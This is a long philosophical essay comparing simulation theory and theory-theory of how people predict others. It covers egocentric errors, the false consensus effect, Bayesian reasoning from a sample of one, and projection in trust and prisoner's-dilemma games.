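# Predicting other people by imagining oneself in their place, and why it fails for unlike minds

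## Two accounts of how people predict one another

Philosophers and psychologists use the word "mindreading" for the everyday practice of attributing beliefs, desires, feelings and intentions to other people and predicting from these what they will do. Someone who knows that Steve wants a banana, and that he believes there are none at home but some at the grocery store, can guess where he is going when he leaves the house. Hardly anyone disputes that people do this all the time and often do it well. Two answers have dominated the debate about how they do it since the 1980s. One is that people use their own minds as a model of other minds, and the other is that they apply a body of knowledge about how minds work.

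Suppose a chess player is trying to guess her opponent's next move. According to the first account, simulation theory, she imagines herself in his place, pretending to want what he wants and to believe what he believes about the position. She then uses her ordinary decision-making to choose a move based on these pretended desires and beliefs. If she decides to take the bishop, she doesn't act on the decision but attributes it to him, and so expects to lose her bishop. *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry co-written by one of the theory's founders, explains that on this view nobody needs a store of general information about what makes people tick, because "we just do the ticking for them".

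On the second answer, she reasons from general principles that connect what people perceive, want and believe with what they do. This view is called theory-theory because it holds that people use a theory to predict one another. One principle is roughly that if someone wants an outcome and believes a certain action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, they will decide on that action. She reasons that he wants to win a piece and believes that taking the bishop wins one, so he will take the bishop. She need not be able to state the principle. Davies (1994) explains in *The Mental Simulation Debate* that theory-theorists think of this knowledge as tacit, like the grammar that lets a native speaker hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to give the rule.

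Both routes lead to the same move here, as they usually will, so people's successful predictions do little to show which route they take. But the chess case raises one difficulty for theory-theory. The principle about wants and beliefs includes no knowledge of chess, so it leaves open which move the opponent believes to be good. A strong player will judge that better than a beginner with the same grasp of psychology. In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, Heal (1994) uses this kind of consideration to argue that the ability to think about other people's thoughts extends the ability to think about whatever those thoughts are about. A theory-theorist can answer that skill at chess supplies the premises to which the psychological principle applies. That seems a fair reply, but it means accepting that much of the reasoning behind the prediction lies outside the psychological theory.

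### The plane and the wind tunnel

Stich and Nichols (1992), two critics of simulation theory, illustrate the difference with an analogy in *Folk Psychology*. An engineer wants to know how a new plane will behave at a certain speed. She can calculate the answer using the plane's specifications and a textbook of aerodynamics, or she can build a model and watch it in a wind tunnel. The second method also needs a little theory, since she has to know which properties of the plane to copy, but she can then observe the behavior instead of calculating it.

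Now suppose she has no tunnel and only imagines the model in one. The imagined plane can behave only as she already knows or assumes planes behave, so she is back to relying on stored information. Someone predicting another person, however, has a working human mind to use. Stich and Nichols describe how the predictor's decision-making system could run "off-line", disconnected from the mechanisms that turn decisions into movement and given pretended beliefs and desires in place of real ones. The result will often match the other person's decision if the two people's decision systems are similar and the pretended beliefs and desires are close to the other person's real ones.

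These conditions can fail separately. If the chess player wrongly assumes that her opponent has noticed a threat, her inputs are off, and better information about him will fix the prediction. If he arrives at his moves by a process quite different from hers, he is, for her purposes, an unlike mind, and no amount of care over the inputs will help. (Whether a mind used as a model is really just a theory in another form is a further dispute.)

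### Where the two views came from

The simulation idea is much older than its name. Its defenders trace it to David Hume and Adam Smith, who wrote about sympathy in 1739 and 1759. By the mid-twentieth century, it featured in debates over whether historians should explain human actions the way physicists explain the motion of objects. From the 1960s, however, most philosophers and psychologists assumed that everyday prediction relied on some implicit theory. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published a paper against that assumption in 1986, and Alvin Goldman followed in 1989.

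Theory-theorists disagree about where the knowledge comes from. Alison Gopnik, Henry Wellman and others hold that a child builds it up as a scientist would, by collecting evidence, forming hypotheses and revising them. Nativists hold that its core is innate and matures in a specialised part of the mind. Accounts of simulation also vary. In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Stich and Nichols (1997) complained that the word "simulation" had come to cover so many different processes that it was no longer useful to ask which side was right.

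Many theorists have since combined the two accounts. If I know that Little Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, I can deduce that he is happy without any simulation. But people also recognise cases in which finding a dollar would leave Jimmy indifferent or even upset him, without having learned a list of exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that they do this by putting themselves in Jimmy's situation. If so, people use simulation to check even some predictions that look like the application of a rule.

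### Goldman's three stages

Goldman gave the best-developed account of how a simulation turns into a belief about somebody else. It has three stages:

1. The predictor runs the simulation, which produces a pretended state in her: in the chess case, a pretended decision to take the bishop.
2. She recognises that state by introspection and classifies it as a decision of that kind.
3. She attributes a decision of that kind to her opponent.

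Goldman counts only the last stage as mindreading proper and treats the first two as its causes. His account also covers feelings. For example, Lisa sees John's disgusted face, feels a faint disgust herself, recognises it as disgust, and judges that John is disgusted.

Gordon (2025), a simulation theorist himself, criticizes the second stage in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*. He thinks it repeats the old argument from analogy, in which I observe a state in myself and infer the same state in you, and he thinks the brain doesn't need to do so much judging and classifying. In his alternative, the predictor looks at the world instead of into herself. Suppose Tom believes that Fido is a dog and that all dogs enjoy watching television. To find out whether Tom believes that Fido enjoys television, she takes Tom's two beliefs as given and asks whether Fido enjoys television. Her answer, "yes",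 also tells her what Tom believes, without a further step.

Gordon's case rests largely on the claim that his procedure takes the brain less effort. That is a reason to take it seriously, though brains do not always do things the easiest way. The disagreement matters little for prediction, since in both versions the predictor uses the output of their own process to predict the other person.

### No adjustment as the default

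In *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, Gordon proposes that someone simulating another person starts with all her own beliefs and wants and changes them only as needed. Suppose she is watching a pedestrian with a puddle in their path. If she suspended all her beliefs and wants before guessing what the pedestrian will do, she would lose two assumptions that are very likely true, that the pedestrian sees the puddle and that they dislike getting wet. But she could never make sense of anyone who differs from her if she kept everything unchanged. Gordon compares the process to video compression, which treats each frame as a copy of the one before and stores only the differences.

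So people start from projection, expecting others to think, feel or choose as they do, and adjust only when something goes wrong. If the pedestrian is absorbed in a phone and walks straight into the water, the observer stops counting the puddle among the facts she thinks the pedestrian is acting on. Gordon supposes that such corrections were small for most of human history, when people dealt mainly with members of their own close-knit group, and that they have to be much larger between distant cultures. His account of the past is plausible, but he offers no measurements to support it.

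This default is compatible with both accounts. Gordon quotes a message from Rebecca Saxe, a neuroscientist and a leading proponent of the theory view, who agrees that people explain most everyday actions by citing facts and mention beliefs only in exceptional cases. A theory of mind could include the rule "assume that others see things as you do", so evidence that people project does not by itself show that they simulate.

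Adjusting for how another person differs from oneself takes effort. Suppose a predictor thinks one candidate is obviously better, but remembers remarks or habits of an acquaintance that suggest he will vote for the other. To use this evidence, she has to imagine voting as him, which means setting aside her own preferences. Simulation theorists expect people to fail at this fairly often and make an egocentric error, in which the predictor attributes to the other person the state she would have in his situation, when his actual state is different. The chess player runs the same risk if the bishop is bait. She has to reason as though she did not know about the trap, and if she fails, she will expect her opponent to see it too.

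Young children make a mistake of just this form. In a classic experiment by Wimmer and Perner, which Davies describes, a puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a box and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to the cupboard. Where will Maxi look when he comes back? Five-year-olds point to the box. Children of three to four point to the cupboard, where they themselves know the chocolate to be. Simulation theorists say that the younger children cannot yet imagine being someone with a different view of the facts. Theory-theorists say that these children hold an earlier and cruder theory of the mind, which they later replace. Davies judged that both sides had a principled account of the result, and it is hard to disagree. The experiment shows that unadjusted projection occurs and that children grow out of the crudest form of it. It does not reveal what they grow into. (In adults the best-known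 candidate for a similar mistake is the false consensus effect, in which people who make a choice estimate it to be more common than people who reject it do.)

### Trust, and three games for studying it

When we trust someone, predicting their behaviour wrongly can harm us. Rousseau and colleagues (1998), in *Not So Different After All*, reviewed how several disciplines used the word "trust" and arrived at a definition that many researchers have adopted, in which trust is the intention to accept vulnerability because one has positive expectations of another's intentions or behaviour. People can form these expectations by projection as easily as any others, as when someone lends money to a neighbour because she herself would pay it back.

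Three games recur in the research, each with real money at stake.

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, a study of how people predict an AI chatbot's choices, used these payoffs, in tokens worth a tenth of a cent each:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
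|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 80 for you, 80 for the other | 60 for you, 90 for the other |
| **You defect** | 90 for you, 60 for the other | 70 for you, 70 for the other |

Defecting earns a player 10 tokens more whatever the other does, yet two defectors get 70 each when they could have had 80 by both cooperating. The other player's choice changes her payoff by 20 tokens, twice as much as her own choice does. But a player who cares only about her own tokens doesn't need to predict that choice, because she should defect either way. If players who expect cooperation turn out to cooperate more, something besides the payoffs must connect their expectations to their choices.

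The trust game has two steps. The first player receives a sum of money and may send any part of it to the second. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, commonly by three, and the second player then decides how much to return, if any. If the first player sends $10, the second receives $30, and the first gains only if more than $10 comes back. Here the prediction does affect what a self-interested player should do, because she should send money only if she expects to get back more than a third of the tripled amount. Sending money fits the definition of trust well, although a generous person might send some while expecting nothing in return.

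In the beauty-contest game, success depends only on predicting the other players. In He and colleagues' version, each player enters a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins 5,000 tokens. A player who expects an average of 50 should enter 33, but if she thinks the others have worked this out too, she should go lower. Plain projection, or assuming that the others will choose as she does, doesn't help her, because if everyone else enters her number, a lower one would win unless hers is already 1 or 0.

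## When one mind can serve as a model of another

The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a basic objection to simulation theory in 1987. Suppose someone pretends to be a suspension bridge and imagines what she will do when the wind blows. What she imagines depends on what she knows about physics. Dennett asked why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be any different. To imagine what follows from those beliefs, she would have to know how minds work, and this knowledge would be "something like a theory". If he is right, simulation theory collapses into theory-theory, so philosophers call this the collapse argument.

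The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds another example. Suppose the engineer believes that no bridge can hold more than its own weight, and she imagines a three-ton elephant walking onto a two-ton bridge. The imagined bridge will collapse even if a real one would have held, much as her imagined plane could only behave as she assumed planes do.

Imagining another person's situation often feels like more than applying a theory, but even a vivid experience of standing in their place is compatible with either account. Stich and Nichols point out that when asked how many windows their house has, almost all people report walking from room to room in their imagination and counting, but they can only get the number right by drawing on stored knowledge of the house.

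### Similar systems

Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman accepted what Dennett said about the bridge but denied that it applied to people. Someone who imagines being another person can experiment with her own mind, whereas she has no bridge to experiment with when she imagines being one. If a customer asks her colleague for 17 times 6, she can multiply the numbers herself and predict that he will say 102. She needs no information about how people multiply, because she goes through much the same process as he will. Goldman called this kind of simulation process-driven, as opposed to theory-driven.

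Frank Jackson replied in 1999 that she still relies on psychological theory, but at an earlier step. Multiplying the numbers tells her what the colleague will say only if he is like her, so she must be assuming that he is. She would get that assumption from a general principle such as "human beings are psychologically similar", which is psychological theory.

One answer to Jackson is that the similarity has to exist, but the predictor doesn't have to believe in it. In the same way, a person can dissolve salt in water without knowing the chemistry that makes it dissolve. I think this explains how the prediction comes about. But it also means that the method will run just as smoothly when the similarity is missing, and the predictor will get an answer that feels no different from a correct one.

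The collapse argument still has defenders. Robins argues that Goldman's process-driven simulation turns into a variant of theory-theory once philosophers attend to what tacit knowledge requires. Much depends on what counts as tacit knowledge. If a mechanism tacitly knows a theory whenever its steps correspond to the theory's inferences, then an ordinary decision-making system might already count as knowing that people do what they believe will get them what they want. But even if we call this a theory, the predictor holds it only by being a certain kind of decision-maker, and it will be accurate only about decision-makers of that kind.

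Both sides agree that predicting a radically different system requires a theory of it. Heal and Goldman concede that a person needs a theory of bridges to predict what a bridge will do, and the same would be true of a mind that works quite unlike her own.

Simulation theorists also argue that their account is simpler. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a principle that could be used to predict what someone will do after losing a credit card, and it includes several nested conditions about what the person believes and wants. People already have a system that makes such decisions for themselves, so storing a description of it as well seems unnecessary. Stich and Nichols replied that simulation requires extra machinery to disconnect the decision-making system, feed it pretended inputs and read the result as a prediction. Someone who predicts by theory does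 have to store the description, but she can apply it with the machinery she already uses to predict physical objects. Without a working model of either system, it is hard to say which is simpler.

### Quirks that people share but fail to predict

Stich and Nichols thought that people's mistakes would be more informative. An engineer testing a good model in a wind tunnel doesn't need to know every oddity of the plane, because the model will have the same oddities. Likewise, if people predict others by running their own decision-making, a quirk that everyone shares should show up in the simulation, even if nobody knows about it. A predictor who relies on a theory will miss any quirk that the theory leaves out. Stich and Nichols therefore looked for shared quirks that surprise people.

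Their best-known example comes from an experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer published in 1975. Office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. According to Clark and Wohl (2021), 27 workers chose their own card, and the experimenter gave each of the other 26 a card matched to one that somebody had chosen. On the morning of the lottery, the seller tried to buy the tickets back. The workers who had not chosen asked for $1.96 on average, and those who had chosen asked for $8.67. Stich described the situation to large undergraduate classes and asked the students what they would do. Almost none predicted what the workers did.

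A simulation theorist can reply that the students used the right process on the wrong inputs. They had heard a brief description in a lecture hall and had never owned one of the tickets. If the sellers' prices depended on something the description left out, or on a feeling that is hard to summon on request, the students would predict the wrong price even if their decision-making worked exactly like the sellers'.

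Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, tried to rule out this reply. They had repeated Langer's experiment and shown other people a videotape of it, including the distribution of the tickets, a filler task of grammar questions, and the request for a price. The sellers showed the effect of choice, and the viewers failed to predict it. Everyday predictions often succeed with less information than the viewers had, so Nichols and colleagues argued that a method that needed more could play only a marginal role in ordinary life.

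But another team, which included Josef Perner of the Maxi experiment, could not reproduce the difference between choosers and non-choosers. Nichols and colleagues replied that this didn't matter, because their own sellers had shown the difference and viewers who were simulating should have arrived at the same result. I don't think this reply works. If the difference in their sample was due to chance, for instance because a few people who would have asked high prices anyway ended up among the choosers, the viewers could not have foreseen it by any method.

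Much larger studies have since cast doubt on the usual explanation of Langer's result, that choosing a ticket makes people feel more likely to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and rarely found such a feeling. In one experiment, participants either chose a number from 1 to 6 or received a random one, and could bet up to 50 cents on it. Both groups bet 21 cents on average. To check that people would bet more when choosing gave them a real advantage, the researchers also tested a version in which some numbers had better odds. There, people who could choose bet 25 cents and the others bet 20.

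In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) told 3,064 people that three boxes were equally likely to hold a dollar, then asked them to estimate the chances for each box. Of those who had chosen a box, 22.0% still gave unequal chances, as did 22.2% of those who had received a box at random.

These studies did not measure resale prices, so Langer's sellers may well have behaved as she reported. Klusowski and colleagues suggest other reasons for that behavior. A worker might have chosen a card with her favorite player on it, or expected to regret selling a ticket she had picked if it later won. These are ordinary motives, and Stich's students might have allowed for them if they had known about them. The lottery ticket result is now rather weak evidence against simulation, because it isn't clear what quirk the students failed to predict.

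A study with mugs makes a better case. Nichols and colleagues describe how George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler let university students examine a mug with their school's logo on it. About half of the students then imagined owning the mug and stated, for a range of amounts, whether they would keep it or take the money. Afterwards everyone received a mug and made the same choices for real. In one group, students predicted on average that they would give up the mug for $3.73, but the same students actually wanted $5.40. Students who had made no prediction wanted even more, $6.46. (Psychologists call this tendency to value a thing more once one owns it the endowment effect.)

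Here the predictor and the target are the same person a few minutes apart, so the mistake can't come from a difference in how their minds work. It could still come from wrong inputs, since imagining that one owns a mug may supply the belief that one owns it without the reluctance to part with it. Nichols and colleagues object that if pretending fails in such a simple case, it is a mystery why people's predictions are right so often. The objection is fair, but I think an error of this size is compatible with people usually predicting correctly. The students underestimated their price by about a third. Someone whose pretended feelings are too weak by that much will still predict most everyday decisions correctly, because one option is usually clearly better.

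Theory-theorists can easily explain the mug result, perhaps too easily, by saying that people's theory of psychology doesn't include the endowment effect. *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, by Stich and Nichols, uses "theory" for any internally stored body of information about psychological processes, which may include misinformation. Theory-theorists can then explain almost any mistaken prediction by supposing that this information has a gap or an error in the right place, much as simulation theorists can suppose that the inputs were wrong. A mistake helps to decide between the accounts only if we can independently check what the predictor knew or imagined.

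### Reasons and other causes

Heal avoids much of this trouble by restricting simulation to rational connections between mental states that have content, meaning states that are about something, like a belief that it is raining or a desire for sushi. If I know that you want sushi and believe you can order it by calling Yama Sushi, I can imagine having your desire and belief and conclude that you will call. But suppose you have taken a drug and I want to know what state of mind it will put you in. The drug affects you without giving you a reason to think or feel anything, so I need information about its effects. I could take it myself and see what happens, but that would not be mental simulation.

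This limit would explain another of Stich and Nichols' examples. Experimenters in a mall asked shoppers to judge the quality of several garments, which were in fact identical, and the shoppers strongly preferred the ones on the right. Few people expect this when they imagine the situation. Being on the right is no reason to think a garment is better made, so on Heal's view we shouldn't expect simulation to reveal the preference. The same could be true of the mugs if owning a mug for a few minutes is no reason to value it more, although that is more debatable.

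The risk is that simulation theorists will call a connection non-rational whenever simulation fails to predict it. This would worry Heal less than Goldman. She holds that simulation's substantial role in understanding others is an a priori truth, one we can establish by reflection without experiments. Goldman treats simulation theory as a hypothesis in cognitive science, so experiments like the one with the mugs matter more to his version.

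Heal's restriction also leaves out much that people want to predict. Someone who lends money to a neighbor may need to know how he behaves when drunk, exhausted or frightened, which his reasons will only partly explain. Heal regards such cases as outside the central part of mindreading, but they could matter most to the lender.

### Human diversity and the hybrid accounts

Shaun Gallagher objected in 2007 that people's motives, beliefs, desires and behavior vary too much for one person's simulation to be a reliable guide to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that people differ much less in how they perceive and reason than in what they want and believe. For example, two people who look at the same scene will very probably have the same visual experience. The entry adds that people do make the egocentric errors that simulation theorists expect, such as assuming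 that others know what they themselves know, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge.

The first part seems right but incomplete. Gallagher's list consists mostly of inputs, and a simulator can in principle change those. But the simulator still has to find out what they should be, and she can't learn that from her own mind. The second part is less persuasive, since egocentric errors, like projection in general, are compatible with both accounts.

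Some evidence points the other way. In an experiment by Heinz Wimmer and colleagues, which Stich and Nichols discuss, a child and another person looked into a container and agreed that it held only chocolate nuts. The experimenter then moved one nut into an opaque bag. The other person couldn't see this but heard the experimenter say he had moved something from the container to the bag. When four-year-olds were in that position themselves, they worked out that the bag held a chocolate nut. Yet a substantial majority of them denied that the other person knew what was in it. Most six-year-olds correctly said that the other person knew.

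This is the reverse of an egocentric error, because the children failed to credit the other person with a conclusion they would have drawn themselves. Stich and Nichols take this to show that the younger children had not yet learned that people can know things by inference. I find this stronger evidence against pure simulation than the lottery tickets, but it concerns how young children attribute knowledge, which may differ from how adults predict decisions.

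Many theorists combine the two accounts, but they differ on how much people use each. Some think people rely mainly on a theory and supplement it with simulation. Nichols and Stich themselves defended a view of this kind in 2003. Goldman, Heal and others think people mainly simulate and use theory for the rest.

Huntington's disease, a degenerative brain disorder, offers some evidence that people use both simulation and reasoning to understand others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that patients who have trouble feeling disgust also have trouble recognizing it in other people's faces, even though their perception and their knowledge about disgust are intact. They can still use other visual evidence to tell that someone is disgusted. A natural interpretation is that they can no longer simulate the feeling but can still reason about it. This evidence covers only one emotion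 and doesn't show how people predict choices.

No one has settled how much of mindreading is simulation. Goldman wrote in 2006 that it was unreasonable to demand a precise answer yet. Hybrid accounts also have to explain how people decide which method to use, and Jackson's point is relevant again here. People can simulate someone without any belief about how similar he is to them, but to choose between simulating him and reasoning about him, they need some sense of whether he is like them, and that sense may be wrong.

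### Differences of information, preference and process

Suppose a woman lends money to her neighbor because she would pay it back in his place. There are three quite different ways in which she could be wrong about him:

- **Information.** He thinks the money was a gift. She can correct for this by pretending to believe what he believes, just as older children do with Maxi and the chocolate.
- **Preference.** He knows it was a loan but cares less than she does about keeping his word. She can pretend to have his priorities, though this is harder, because she has to get their strength right. The students with the mugs could not do that even for their own future feelings.
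- **Process.** He gambles compulsively. He wants to repay her and knows when the money is due, but when he has cash in his hand he bets it. If she imagines having his wants and beliefs, she will still conclude that he will pay.

Some notation shows why the last case is different. The predictor turns beliefs and wants into a decision by a process *f*, and the other person does so by a process *g*. If he has beliefs *b* and wants *w*, he decides on *g*(*b*, *w*). Her simulation, even with every input correct, gives *f*(*b*, *w*). If *f* and *g* are the same, any mistake must come from the inputs, and better information about him will reduce it. If they differ, she can have all the inputs right and still be wrong.

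A child who always forgets to carry would do the earlier multiplication differently. Asked for 17 times 6, he works out that 7 times 6 is 42, writes down the 2 and forgets the 4. Then he works out that 1 times 6 is 6, and answers 62. The predictor knows the question and knows that he wants to get it right, so she expects 102. She could reach 62 by pretending that the question was 31 times 2, but she would already have to know his answer to choose that question. She needs to know that he doesn't carry. Then she can follow his procedure and predict that he will say 13 times 7 is 71. She is then relying on a small theory of how he multiplies, just as someone who imagines being the bridge in Dennett's example relies on a theory of bridges.

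A prediction can be right even when the two processes differ. A calculator also gives 102, although it doesn't multiply the way she does. Gordon noted, in a passage that Stich and Nichols quote, that chess players report picturing the board from the other side even when their opponent is a computer. This can work whenever the two procedures lead to the same move. So the other mind doesn't have to work the way the predictor's does, as long as it gives the same results in the cases she wants to predict. But agreement in familiar cases doesn't guarantee agreement in new ones. The child who forgets to carry still gets 12 times 4 right, because there is nothing to carry, but will get the wrong answer to a problem that requires carrying.

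When a prediction fails, it may not be clear from the outcome which kind of difference was responsible. If the neighbor doesn't repay the loan, the lender may decide that he never cared about repaying her, and next time lend only to people who seem to care. That would protect her from someone with different priorities, but not from another compulsive gambler who sincerely means to pay.

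## How much one's own choice says about other people

A woman who lends her neighbor money because she would repay it herself is generalizing from a single case. Many psychologists used to consider this a plain mistake. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, trace that view to Ross, Greene and House, who named the false consensus effect. In 1977, Ross and his colleagues argued that anyone who knows something about other people should ignore a sample of one. They added that if people who make a choice give a higher estimate of how common it is than people who reject it, at least one group must be wrong.

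The psychologist Robyn Dawes replied in 1989 that both groups could be reasoning well, because they have different evidence. Suppose a woman draws a blue chip from an urn of unknown contents while her fiancé draws nothing. She should estimate a higher share of blue chips than he does. Likewise, if she enjoys Bergman's films and he doesn't, she should think they are more popular than he does, as long as neither knows the other's taste.

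This defense of projection doesn't depend on simulation, because learning from a chip doesn't require imagining oneself in its place. The woman doesn't need to know how other people make their choices, but she does need to belong to the same population as the people she is predicting and have no special reason to think she is unusual in it.

### The sample of one

Let *x* be the share of a population who would choose A rather than B. Suppose she starts out with no idea what *x* is and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Her best estimate of *x* is then one-half. Now she notices that she would choose A herself. This would be twice as likely if *x* were 80% as it would be if *x* were 40%, so she should weight each possible value of *x* in proportion to *x*. Her new estimate is the weighted average, with both integrals running from 0 to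 1:

∫ *x* · *x* d*x* ÷ ∫ *x* d*x* = 1/3 ÷ 1/2 = 2/3

If she would choose B, the weights are proportional to 1 − *x* and the average is 1/3. Two people who start from the same ignorance and make no errors, but choose differently, should therefore reach estimates 33 percentage points apart.

Dawes thought the effect that Ross and colleagues had found was about as large as statistics would justify. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) describes one of these studies, in which researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Those who would wear it predicted that 61% of other students would too, and those who wouldn't predicted 30%. That gap of 31 points is close to 33, but the students presumably had some idea of how their classmates felt about looking foolish in public, and any such knowledge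 makes the justified gap smaller.

To see how much smaller, suppose she has also seen *n* other people choose, and *k* of them chose A. Without her own choice, her estimate would be (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. Her own choice counts as one more observation. If she chooses A the estimate becomes (*k* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and if she chooses B it becomes (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 3), so the gap is 1/(*n* + 3):

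| Other people seen | Justified gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33 points |
| 1 | 25 points |
| 3 | 17 points |
| 20 | 4 points |

For example, if 12 of 20 others chose A, she should estimate 61% if she would choose A and 57% if she would choose B. (Krueger and Clement give a gap of 4.55 points between the two estimates because they count one's own choice among the 20.) Her own choice should count as much as anyone else's. If she chooses A and the only other person she has seen chose B, her estimate should return to one-half. Krueger and Clement's experiments suggest that people give their own choice too much weight when they know what others chose.

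General knowledge can also shrink the gap. For any prior with mean *m* and variance *v*, the gap is *v*/(*m*(1 − *m*)). Someone who is sure that *x* lies between 40% and 60%, and considers every value in that range equally likely, should move her estimate up or down by less than one percentage point after taking her own choice into account.

Dawes argued that people can learn something even from one case, because anyone who ignores a sample of one would have to ignore a sample of any size. If she learned nothing from the first observation, she would be in the same position when the second arrived, and would learn nothing from it either.

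Hoch pointed out in 1987 that projection can also make people more accurate, because most people are in the majority more often than not. Krueger and Clement illustrate this with four actors, two of whom 70% of moviegoers like and two of whom only 30% like. If a person's taste in one actor is independent of her taste in the others, the likes of 65% of moviegoers will correlate positively with the actors' popularity, and the likes of only 8% will correlate negatively. Most people who project will therefore get some sense of which actors are popular. The few with unusual tastes will be misled, and they can't tell from their tastes alone that they are exceptions.

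The benefit also depends on people knowing what they themselves would choose. The students in Loewenstein and Adler's study who underestimated the price they would ask for a mug would have based their predictions of others on a wrong estimate of themselves. In *Heuristic Trust*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2025) note that the first player in a trust game has to project twice, first working out what she would return as the receiver and then assuming that the actual receiver will do the same. They expect her prediction to be only weakly related to the receiver's behavior, though better than a coin flip.

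### When the other person may not be one of us

Suppose she isn't sure that the person she is predicting comes from her own population. Let *s* be the probability that he is "one of us", and suppose she knows nothing about how outsiders choose, so that her estimate for them is one-half. If she would choose A, the probability that he would choose A is

*s* × 2/3 + (1 − *s*) × 1/2

The values of *s* here are only illustrative. If she would choose A, the estimate with *s* = 0.9 is 65%, slightly below the 67% for someone certain to be from her own population. With *s* = 0.1 it is about 52%, or 48% if she would choose B. At this lower value, her own choice changes her estimate less than it would for a member of her own population after she had seen 20 others choose. If she projected as usual and said 67%, she would be 15 points too confident.

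She is at 52% because she doesn't know what he will do, not because she knows that outsiders divide evenly, so a little evidence about outsiders would change her estimate a lot. If she had seen three of them choose and all three chose B, her estimate for outsiders would fall to 1/5, and her estimate for him, with *s* still at 0.1, would fall to about 25%.

People seem to project less onto outsiders. Krueger (2008) writes that most people strongly expect members of their own group to act as they do but remain "relatively agnostic" about members of other groups. This roughly matches the even prior. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2013), in *Evidential equilibria*, cite an experiment by Acevedo and Krueger in which people treated their own choices as evidence about human partners but not about nonhuman ones.

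The formula doesn't include a way to find *s*, and she can't work it out from her own choice. She has to estimate it from signs such as a shared language or neighborhood, which may have little to do with the choice in question. Judging by those signs, she would count a compulsive gambler next door as similar to herself.

### Projection in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose a player in He and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma expects the other to match her choice with probability *p*, whichever choice she makes. Her average earnings in tokens are then:

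- if she cooperates, for 80 when the choices match and 60 when they differ, 80*p* + 60(1 − *p*) = 60 + 20*p*
- if she defects, for 70 when they match and 90 when they differ, 70*p* + 90(1 − *p*) = 90 − 20*p*

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff only when *p* is above 0.75. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) gives a general formula for this threshold, (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is what a player gains by defecting divided by what she gains if the other cooperates. Here *r* is 10/20. In Lewis's example, defecting gains a player a thousand dollars and the other's cooperation gains her a million, so *p* has to be only slightly above 0.5.

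Joachim Krueger has used this reasoning to explain why many people cooperate with strangers they will never meet again, even though defecting always yields a higher payoff. A player who thinks the other will probably do as she does sees two likely outcomes, both cooperating or both defecting, and she prefers the first. *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Krueger, Ullrich and Chen, 2016) argues that she only has to treat her choice as a sign of what most people choose, without any magical belief that it influences the other player. *Social Projection as a Source of Cooperation* adds that the theory correctly predicts that cooperation varies with the payoffs, as the threshold implies.

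With He and colleagues' payoffs, however, a sample of one is not enough to make cooperating the better choice. It gives a *p* of 2/3, so she would expect about 73 tokens from cooperating and 77 from defecting. Doubts about whether the other player is one of us lower *p* further. To favor cooperating, she needs some reason to think that people in her population tend to act alike. If she believed that either 90% or 10% of them cooperate, and had no idea which, her own choice would raise *p* to 82% and she would expect more tokens from cooperating. Krueger's account therefore works in games like this one only if people project quite strongly, whether or not they have good grounds for it.

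### Evidence without influence

Many philosophers think this calculation goes wrong however high *p* is. Dhami and al-Nowaihi give an example in which projection is harmless. A woman who hopes to run into a colleague on the way to work guesses that he will take the route she likes best, because he has similar tastes. She makes one prediction from her own preference and then acts on it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the player makes a different prediction for each option. She thinks the other player will probably cooperate if she cooperates and probably defect if she defects, although her choice cannot affect his.

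She can't affect the probability that he cooperates, so it should be the same in both calculations. Defecting then leaves her 10 tokens better off than cooperating, however high that probability is. Lewis concluded that it is rational to defect "no matter how much alike the two partners may be".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* compares a player's choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma to tossing a coin of unknown bias. Getting heads is evidence that the next toss will also be heads, but doesn't cause it. On this view, a player should defect even against her psychological twin, because her cooperation would be evidence that the twin is cooperating but wouldn't make the twin cooperate.

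Lewis also showed that her situation has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. In it, someone can take a visible thousand dollars or leave it, and she will find a million in a closed box only if a reliable predictor expected her to leave the thousand. The predictor could put a replica of her in the same situation and see what it does. Lewis observed that the most readily available replica of a person is another person, though usually not a very exact one.

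Some philosophers answer that people who leave the thousand usually end up richer, just as players who cooperate with their twins get 80 tokens while defectors get 70. Causal decision theorists reply that each of those cooperators would have got 90 by defecting. A proposed compromise is that it is rational to become the sort of person who leaves the thousand, because the predictor will notice, even if leaving it is irrational once the boxes are filled. This compromise doesn't help two anonymous strangers, since neither can tell what sort of person the other has become.

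Krueger's reasoning has another weakness. A player who feels inclined to cooperate can already treat that inclination as her sample of one. If she then defects for the extra 10 tokens, it isn't clear why she should think the other player is any less likely to cooperate.

Projection could still explain why people cooperate, even if it doesn't justify cooperating. Dhami and al-Nowaihi argue this, saying the reasoning is less than fully rational but describes many players well. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments by Shafir and Tversky, which Busemeyer and Pothos (2012) discuss in *Social projection and a quantum approach for behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma*. In these experiments, 97% of players defected when they knew the other player had defected, and 84% did when they knew the other had cooperated, but only 63% did when they didn't know the other's choice.

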